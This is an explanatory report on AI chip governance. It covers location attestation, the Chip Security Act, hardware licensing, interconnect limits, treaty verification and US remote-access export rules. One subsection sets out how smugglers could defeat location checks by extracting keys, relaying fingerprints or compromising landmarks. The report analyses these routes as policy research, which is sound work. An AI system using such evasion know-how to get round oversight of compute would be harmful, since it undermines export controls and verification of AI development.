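The secret key comes from a feature called attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity and what software it is running. NVIDIA built it for customers who process confidential data. Its Fleet Intelligence software now uses attestation to check whole data centres, according to NVIDIA's introduction to the product. A program on each server requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs them, and the program sends them to NVIDIA, which compares them with the values it recorded when it built the firmware. The GPU passes only if they match. The software repeats this check every day or whenever the owner asks.

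A replica server with a copied sticker would fail attestation because it couldn't produce the signature. But a genuine chip would pass whether it was in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur, so attestation shows only which chip is responding. The delay in its response is the only evidence of where it is.

Fleet Intelligence also records power use, temperature, how busy each chip is, memory and link errors, and software versions. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* says the software can identify the country a chip is in. At that time, customers could choose whether to install it.

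The software can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it can't prove the identity of a Hopper chip such as the H100 or H200. This seems to be a limit of the software rather than the chips, given the H100 prototype. It is also less serious than it would have been in 2024, because the US government now licenses some H200 sales to China but still refuses sales of Blackwell and Rubin.

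On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software, so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers alone by May.

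The requirement is a step forward because not every customer can opt out any longer. However, NVIDIA makes the chips, writes the software and runs the servers that check them, and it earns money from the customers it is checking. Huang himself wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling alone. The system would be easier to trust if the government or an independent auditor ran some of the landmarks.

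### How a smuggler could beat the check

A smuggler couldn't fool a location check by having an ordinary computer in Malaysia forward each challenge to a chip in China. The reply needs the chip's signature, and fetching it from China would add at least 20 milliseconds. The computer could reply in time only if it had its own copy of the chip's secret key.

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract that key. They propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware, and recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay use a similar fingerprint, based on how long each part of a chip takes to read different parts of its memory, and argue that a nearby computer couldn't imitate it.

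That protection is weaker than it sounds, because Alpay and Alpay's test timed a reply from the server's network connection and measured the GPU's fingerprint separately. A computer near the landmark could answer the timed message itself and then pass on a fingerprint from a chip in China. To prevent this, the chip would have to produce the fingerprint fast enough to be part of the timed reply.

A smuggler could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. The system can tolerate this if most of the other landmarks remain uncompromised. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that software checks would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips at once. This is plausible, though a method for extracting keys might become easy to repeat once someone has found it.

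The simplest way to avoid the check is to keep the chip from contacting a landmark, and a smuggled chip in China would never contact one. A chip also can't respond to the check while it is in a box, and investigators have found that most diversion happens in transit. The system can still detect that a chip is missing, but only if the government keeps a register of who bought each chip and sets a deadline for the chip's first reply.

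Location checks also can't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia, which takes a different kind of rule.

### Other ways to check

Regulators could use other methods too, especially for older chips. This table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings:

| Method | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | Sellers can forge them |
| Visiting the site | High | Slow and expensive, and owners may set up replicas |
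| Live video inspection | Medium | AI-generated video could replace the real picture |
| Asking owners to send back random chips | High | Embassies need space and trained staff |
| Measuring delay | High | Can't see chips before installation |

A random return request would give the owner a day or two to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If the owner had diverted a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 randomly chosen chips would include at least one missing chip 88% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{20}$). Data centres can already handle chip swaps. In one set of 1,056 A100s and H100s, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year.

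Inspections and returns take too much work to use on every shipment, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. This seems sensible because the Bureau of Industry and Security has only enough staff to visit a small share of sites.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have been trying to make such checks mandatory since May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and a bipartisan group of eight members introduced it in the House (Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025)). The original version gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips.

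A revised draft from July 2025 (House Rules Committee, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) extended the deadline to one year and gave companies more choice. They could use delay measurements, regular site audits or, in some cases, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The draft allowed but didn't require Commerce to keep a record of each chip's location and user.

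The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would have officials study which mechanisms can reliably detect diversion, what they would cost and how to encourage companies to adopt them. By November the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, though the White House hadn't endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

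It was one of the three bills that negotiators agreed on 3 December to include in the final defence bill. As of 4 December it wasn't yet law, and the final text wasn't public. Eastland reports that it would direct the Commerce Department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

Because of the word "or", how much the law achieves could depend heavily on the rules that Commerce writes. If a company can comply by counting its chips once a year, it could move them between counts, and someone might fool an inspector with replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case. If Commerce requires frequent signed replies and a register, smuggling would become much harder.

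### Cost, privacy and back doors

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warned that their cost could be too great. IAPS estimates that developing the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 landmarks, at about $25,000 a year each. For a million chips, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip per year, which is trivial beside a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate leaves out what owners would spend on changing their networks and handling false alarms, but even several times that cost would be small. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found delay checks to be the cheapest option, according to Infobae.

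The association wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that NVIDIA, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet them. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says it never put anything in writing. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software-based checks are "technically feasible to develop", and NVIDIA has since made its own software compulsory for some customers. It is hard to argue that the technology can't work at all. The trade groups were more reasonable in July 2025, when they asked for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation, since a high rate of false alarms would overwhelm the few investigators available.

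Privacy depends on what the software sends. A delay check needs only a signed reply, which gives an approximate location and nothing about what the chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA much more, including how busy each chip is, which a cloud company might not want its supplier to know. NVIDIA has published the agent's code so customers can see what it collects. An opinion article, Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, objects that one version of the bill raised the possibility of checking what chips are used for, which would be far more intrusive. Congress could avoid this by limiting the law to location checks.

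Critics also worry that any new function gives hackers another way in. The risk is fairly small for a delay check, because the chip already has the key and the software that signs with it, and the agent can read data but not change settings. Some risk remains because owners have to open their networks to outside messages, which some secure data centres may not be willing to do.

After the bill proposed tracking, China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20 and made a more serious accusation. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors or "kill switches", which would let someone turn a chip off remotely. A delay check needs neither. The July 2025 draft also stated that nothing in it directed Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

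Foreign buyers still have some reason to wonder whether stricter controls will follow. The outline for location checks suggests that future chips could slow down or stop if they fail a check. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a law next year under which an advanced chip would need a valid licence to operate.

The Dataquest article warns that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. This threat is limited for now because Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers, but it would grow if Huawei had chips to spare. A guarantee in the law that location checks can't turn a chip off would help to counter it.

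## Chips that measure and limit their own use

A location check shows roughly where a chip is, but nothing about what it computes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for inspectors to find out whether a company or country had trained a model that broke an agreed rule, such as a limit on training compute. The system has four parts:

- The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
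- The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate weights.
- Inspectors choose chips at random. The developer has to match each saved copy to a training record, and the two sides check together that repeating the training would produce those weights.
- Countries that make chips track every sale, so that nobody can hide chips from the inspectors.

As with random return requests, checking a small sample of chips is enough. If a forbidden run used 1% of a developer's chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one chip from that run 95% of the time. But the system would detect a violation only after it happened, and Shavit did not resolve how to prove that a training record is genuine.

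Two reports from January 2024 considered chips that could also prevent violations. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. It proposes a security module on every data-centre AI chip that would block the chip unless it had current firmware and, where required, a current licence. In the other, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND propose ways to license chips and limit the links between them.

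### A budget that a licence renews

Under offline licensing, a chip works properly only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. A "stop" signal wouldn't be reliable, because the owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues therefore conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) that a remote off switch has to work by withholding permission to run.

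The licence can have an expiry date or a budget of operations. With a budget, it could work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which the owner sends to the regulator.
2. The regulator signs the number together with a budget, and the owner loads the signed licence onto the chip. The chip itself doesn't need an internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which the factory has built into the circuits. The random number is new each time, so an old licence won't work again.
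4. A counter subtracts each operation from the budget. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads another licence.

If the regulator granted each H100 a budget of 10²¹ operations, a chip running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would use it up in 29 days. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.8 × 10²¹ for each of its 2,048 chips. With this budget, every chip would have needed one renewal during the run, giving the regulator a chance to ask what DeepSeek was training.

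*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the RAND scheme, in which a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, an H100 would need more than three years to do another 10²¹ operations.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a firmware update could add a minimal version of such a mechanism to existing chips within a year, if they have certain fairly common security features. For future chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more secure design with thousands of small security blocks. Each block would check for a licence and control an essential part of the chip's circuitry. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks this budget is tight once each block has its own protection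 against tampering. Even ten times as many transistors would be only 5% of the total, though that is enough to matter to a chipmaker.

It is also hard to tell from a budget what the chip will be used for. A budget of 10²¹ operations is enough for a 70-billion-weight model to read or write about 7 billion tokens. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s might need that budget for every chip just to serve its customers, but the combined budgets would be enough for 27 training runs like DeepSeek-V3's.

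### Fast links only within a fixed set

Limits on the connections between chips are meant to let a company run models without letting it train large ones. Under the RAND proposal, which Kulp and colleagues call "Fixed Set", a chip can exchange data quickly only with a small group of chips approved in advance. A group large enough to hold a model can run it for users without outside connections. Large training runs, however, use many copies of a model, which have to keep exchanging the updates they calculate, and the slow connections between groups would hinder this.

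*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the data rates needed to train and serve DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. In training, each copy of the model has to send about 1.34 terabytes of gradients and receive the same amount at every step, or roughly 270 GB/s in total if a step takes 10 seconds. To serve users, a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second needs only about 1.4 MB/s, at two bytes per token.

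How well this works depends on the limit. Ansari mentions a proposal, which came out of a Bureau of Industry and Security request for comments, to allow less than 1 GB/s outside the group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 1 MB/s. For a group of 72 chips, the limits would have these effects:

| Limit on traffic leaving or entering the group | Time to send one step's gradients | Time to load the model (8-bit weights) |
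|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s for each chip | 19 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 GB/s for the whole group | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1 MB/s for the whole group | 15.5 days | 7.8 days |

A limit of 1 GB/s per chip would do little to prevent training. The strictest limit would make training infeasible, but operators would need an exception for loading models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a server the inspectors trust could check the weights and then pass them on at full speed.

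A test of the idea used two servers with two A100s each. Training a model with 8 billion weights produced 2 to 3 GB/s of traffic between the servers. Answering text prompts produced about 10 KB/s, and generating images produced at most 700 KB/s. A training method that exchanges updates only every 500 steps cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the traffic still came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, which were easy to detect.

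The test was tiny, but it is good evidence that training and inference look different on a network. It provides no evidence that a regulator could enforce the limit, because the monitoring software ran on the developer's own machines, where the developer could falsify the readings.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because most of the work is generating text. The groups that generate it normally need the latest weights, and sending all of DeepSeek-R1's weights at 1 MB/s would take more than a week. But if the developer trained only a small set of extra weights, a thousandth the size of the model, an update would take 11 minutes. A link limit could therefore stop a country from pretraining a new large model but still allow it to improve one it already had.

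### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose a more general system called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, which handles all traffic between the chip and the outside world. If someone tries to break in, the system erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip.

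The guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results of a computation. Suppose three chips perform 2 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ operations to produce a set of weights. A guarantee processor can add up their receipts and sign a statement that the weights took fewer than 10²¹ operations. An inspector sees only that statement. The receipts must record where each contribution came from, because otherwise the same work could count several times.

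Receipts can also help show what a developer did not do. At peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If receipts show that 10²⁵ operations went into answering users, and the guarantee processors confirm that the chips were otherwise idle, the developer cannot have used those chips for a secret training run in that time.

An evaluator could use the same system to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. Researchers have built a prototype of this with existing security features. Governments could also use the guarantee processor to enforce rules, for example by blocking training runs above a limit or requiring a licence for them.

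David "davidad" Dalrymple originally imagined a chip that would enforce agreed rules by itself and report nothing. He and his co-authors now think this probably isn't feasible, at least at first. A chip can't detect whether someone looking for security flaws wants to repair or exploit them, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a processor to check. Their 2025 design therefore relies more on owners proving claims to an outside party.

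### What exists and how long the rest would take

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. The highest rating is "currently deployable". A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, one that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

| Mechanism | What current chips and data centres have | What is missing | Ansari's rating |
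|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Secret keys and a check that the firmware is genuine | A licence check that withstands tampering by the owner | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | Counters for operations, memory use and link traffic | Counters that the owner can't alter | Requires R&D |
| Link limits | Fast links within a rack and slower ones outside it | Chips that enforce the limit themselves | Speculative in chips, near-term in outside network equipment |
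| FlexHEGs | Encryption and attestation | The guarantee processor, the enclosure and software for checking claims | Requires R&D |

Ansari based these ratings on a personal reading of the published research, not a survey of engineers. They are compatible with the estimate that a firmware version of offline licensing could be ready within a year, because that version would be much easier to defeat. For example, the H100's counters are accessible through its firmware, and NVIDIA designed them for finding faults.

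CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate security. Ansari adds four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough, a figure also from Aarne and colleagues. A project that started in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would therefore finish between October 2031 and April 2034. Governments can require such features only while a few countries control advanced chipmaking, and Ansari expects that to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. Nobody can predict this precisely, but there seems to be little time to spare.

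Chips sold before the change would still be a problem. If the world's computing power doubled every year, they would provide only about 6% of it after four years, but the 100,000 H100s in the licensing example could still do 10²⁶ operations a month for as long as they worked. Shavit accepts that inspectors can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size because of unmonitored chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests attaching monitoring devices to chips already in use. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips, and sensors would take measurements such as power use. Computers that both sides trust would then check whether this data matched the work the owner had declared. This would avoid much of the wait for new chips, though the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

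### Checking a treaty

If countries agreed to limit AI development, inspectors would have to confirm that each country's declared work followed the rules and that it had no undeclared work or hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this:

- security features built into the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
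- national intelligence agencies

They believe each could provide meaningful evidence by itself once governments had fully developed it. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. Methods that rely on chips or attached devices could provide much more detail, but until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around them. Ansari similarly concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

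A treaty can hold with imperfect monitoring, according to a simple model that Petrie and colleagues describe. The monitoring has to catch a cheating country early enough to keep its chance of winning the race at or below 75%. The treaty is then stable if countries think an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe and value winning no more than about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power.

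These figures seem to assume, roughly, that keeping the treaty is worth 1 and that losing or a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating would then be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping the treaty. A government that thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible would have a reason to cheat, so the model depends on countries agreeing about the danger at least as much as on the quality of the chips.

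### When chips and models change

A plain count of operations survives new number formats fairly well. The table shows how many operations different licences would allow on one Blackwell Ultra chip running at 40% of its peak speed, in units of 10²¹:

| Number format | Budget of 10²¹ operations | Licence that lasts 30 days | Budget weighted by bit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
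| 8-bit | 1 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 1 | 15.6 | 4 |

Training a similar model takes about as many operations in 4 bits as in 16, so only a budget that counts operations equally, regardless of bit width, allows about the same amount of training in every format. But someone has to define what counts as one operation, and a counter with a fixed definition could give misleading results on a later chip with new kinds of instructions.

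Link limits are more fragile because training methods can exchange updates less often. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a method that exchanges updates every 500 steps computes for 83 minutes between exchanges. With a limit of 1 GB/s for the whole group, each exchange would add 22 minutes, which slows training by about a quarter. The same limit would slow training more than a hundredfold if updates were exchanged at every step. At 1 MB/s, each exchange would take 15.5 days even with the less frequent schedule, so the stricter limit would still work against this method.

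But the limit can't become much stricter because, by Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate, a busy group of 72 chips needs slightly more than 1 MB/s just to serve its users. Training methods are also still improving. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) say in *Pooling Europe's compute* that techniques for training across separate data centres have matured rapidly since 2023.

The approved groups also become more powerful as chips improve. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, by Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, gives the example of a rack of 72 GB200 chips serving a model with an estimated 6 trillion weights. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved, that rack would take about 20 months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run. A Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 chips, would take less than six months.

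A limit on the number of chips in a group would get weaker with each generation, as chips get faster. It would also block designs like Groq's, which need more than a thousand chips to run a large model but are poor at training. Limiting the group's total arithmetic speed would avoid both problems.

Petrie and colleagues worry that a developer could get around training limits by combining many smaller models, each under the limit, into one large system, which they compare to a mixture of experts. This workaround is a more serious problem with loosely connected systems than with models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts exchange data in nearly every layer. Guarantee processors could record those exchanges.

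A rule built permanently into hardware could also stop chip design from changing, because chipmakers would have to keep whatever features the rule measured. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, therefore requires that governments be able to change the rules "without retooling the hardware". In the 2025 design, a guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months.

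Updates can change the rules a guarantee processor enforces, but they can't make it faster. An H100 exchanges 0.9 TB/s with other chips in its server. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, a Rubin exchanges about 3.6 TB/s with other chips in its rack. A guarantee processor just fast enough for the H100 would therefore slow Rubin's links by 75%, so chipmakers would probably need a new one for each generation. Ansari notes that researchers haven't yet published how much this kind of supervision would reduce performance.

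### Tampering, mistrust and the off switch

Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in processors designed to be secure, though an attack that must be carried out separately on each chip is hard to repeat on thousands. Ansari argues that the protection doesn't have to be perfect. To deter a company that wants to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule, it only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government with its own chip laboratories may be able to defeat any protection, so the realistic aim is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find later. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work on a similar principle.

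CNAS recommends that exported chips get firmware licences first, then protection that reveals tampering, and eventually protection strong enough to make inspections less necessary. This approach suits countries that let inspectors in, but evidence of tampering is of little use in other countries because nobody can inspect the chips.

Buyers may also suspect that the maker has hidden something in the chip, as China's internet regulator did with the H20. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may look for other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement.

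Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs and source code, and letting foreign experts take sample chips apart to compare them with the designs. But Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to check a scanned chip against its published design. Monitoring devices that both sides have examined may be easier to trust, because they can be much simpler than an AI chip.

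Chip companies have little reason to risk sales by adding such features voluntarily. CNAS (2024) therefore recommended that the Commerce Department exempt exported chips from new restrictions if the chips have an approved set of security and governance features. Some customers may want part of the technology anyway. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that it could help protect model weights and training data from unauthorised access.

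The most serious objection is that a government could misuse the power to switch off another country's chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that several governments could share control of the licences. The details matter a great deal, because a chip stops when it *doesn't* get a licence. Suppose five governments share control:

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | Who can keep a chip running | Who can shut it down |
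|---|---|---|
| One of five | Any one government | Only all five together |
| Three of five | Any three | Any three |
| All five | Only all five together | Any one government |

Requiring unanimous approval would let any one government shut off the chips by refusing. A majority rule is a better compromise, though a country without allies among the five would still be vulnerable.

Governments could also limit what the switch does. Petrie and colleagues propose a basic set of permitted uses that would continue without a licence, such as small clusters or models that officials had already approved. Mistakes in these permissions would be hard to fix, however, because the permissions are meant to stop governments from taking them away later.

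Another option is to use the chips only for verification, with no ability to block anything. A country could still break an agreement, but others would be more likely to find out. This is probably the only version that rival powers would accept soon. An American law that made exported chips depend on licences from Washington wouldn't need those powers' consent, but it would give foreign buyers the strongest reason to choose other chips.

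## Rules that count total computing power

A licence budget covers the computation done by one chip. Governments also add up computing power across many chips, so designers gain less by changing any one chip. Export rules count the combined speed of all the chips a customer can use, while AI safety laws count the total operations a developer used to train a model.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

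From October 2023, companies based in China couldn't buy advanced American chips even for use abroad, but the rules didn't clearly stop them from renting such chips. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported large numbers of chips and supplied computing power to China over the internet, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, while the agency was still collecting comments. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP, which is how the rules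 measure a chip's speed. The list consists of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is based in China, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The rule has several provisions against evasion:

- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", and the link can be purely digital.
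- If a data centre starts serving listed companies above the limit after its chips arrive, its operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days to get one.
- Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.
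- A customer from an unlisted country can also trigger the requirement if it trains models for a listed company or supplies models to one, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. To qualify, the system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by saying that operators serving recommender systems need a licence after 90 days. The exemption will also be hard to police, because chips used for a recommender system can later be used to train a language model.

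The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review notes that chips installed there haven't been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent them without triggering this control.

A separate provision requires a licence for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for certain approved entities.

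### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The new rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have limited the total computing power most countries could buy. The United States and 18 allies could have bought without limit, while embargoed countries would have faced a presumption of denial. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the default allocation for every other country as 790 million TPP, which is about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year would not have needed a licence.

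It would also have restricted exports of unpublished weights for models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)). BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, so there is no evidence of how well national allocations would have worked.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so 757 of them stay just under the limit. That is a little over a third as many chips as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, they would take 143 days to repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run, which used about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and 386 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in EU law.

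These times assume that the chips run without interruption and that training needs the same number of operations in any number format. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, the limit allows more operations per second in shorter formats:

| Format | Peak speed allowed (PFLOP/s) | Time to train DeepSeek-V3 | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
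| 16-bit | 750 | 143 days | 386 days | 10.6 years |
| 8-bit | 1,500 | 71 days | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 4-bit | 3,000 | 36 days | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The last two rows are best cases, since training in short formats has so far gained much less than the peak speeds suggest. Still, as developers learn to train in shorter formats, the same limit allows more training.

Under the limit, a Chinese company can therefore still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips, but it has to wait several months for each attempt. That delay matters a great deal because developers run many experiments before the final run. For a model at the 10²⁶ level, the wait is prohibitively long.

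The limit is weaker for running models, because TPP doesn't measure memory. It allows as many H200s as H100s, although the H200s could generate about 50% more text by the earlier roofline estimate. Chips below the thresholds for individual chips, such as the H20, apparently don't count towards the total. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that BIS left those thresholds unchanged.

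The rule also sets the limit for each data centre or linked group, not for each customer. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, as long as none of them served other listed companies on a large scale.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS's legal power covers exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. For years it told cloud companies that renting out computing power was none of these, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale infers that BIS itself thought it needed a change in the law. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access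 Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*), but it hasn't become law.

BIS responds by regulating the chip instead of the service. If a data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, the rule treats this as a transfer within the country, which needs a licence. This approach seems fairly safe legally for new shipments, since export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with a product. It is harder to justify for chips that are already abroad and stay in the same rack with the same owner.

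A second dispute is about what BIS's 2023 rule already required. BIS now says the rule required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. National Law Review calls this interpretation retroactive, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable". Congress could at least settle the question of future authority, because the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote use.

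### Thresholds on training compute

The EU, California and New York use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Work meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, synthetic data and fine-tuning | The original training plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Largely the same as California after amendments in 2026 |
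| Other conditions | The Commission can add models below the threshold, and a developer can argue that its model isn't dangerous | The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

None of these laws weights an operation by bit length, so switching to 4-bit training doesn't get a model under the threshold. The EU law mentions only floating-point operations, while California's law also counts operations on whole numbers.

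European Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate the total in two ways. One is to count the operations from the model's design. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, so for $N$ weights in use and $D$ tokens the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

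The second method depends heavily on the utilisation figure. At 39% of 16-bit peak speed, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip hours come to 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the direct count. A regulator who knew only the chip hours and assumed full 8-bit speed would get 2 × 10²⁵ operations and wrongly conclude that the model exceeded the EU threshold.

### Why the count says less about ability than it used to

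Mixture-of-experts models get more out of each operation because they use only some of their weights for each token. The formula, which leaves out attention, gives these totals for pretraining:

| Model | Weights (billion) | Used per token (billion) | Training tokens (trillion) | Operations | If every token used all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 | 405 | 15.6 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
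| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) | 550 | 55 | 20 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek reported that its model beat Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, yet only the Llama model is above the EU threshold. Even Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is two years newer, is below it unless later training increased its total computing power by half. These counts are accurate, but they aren't a good guide to which model is more capable.

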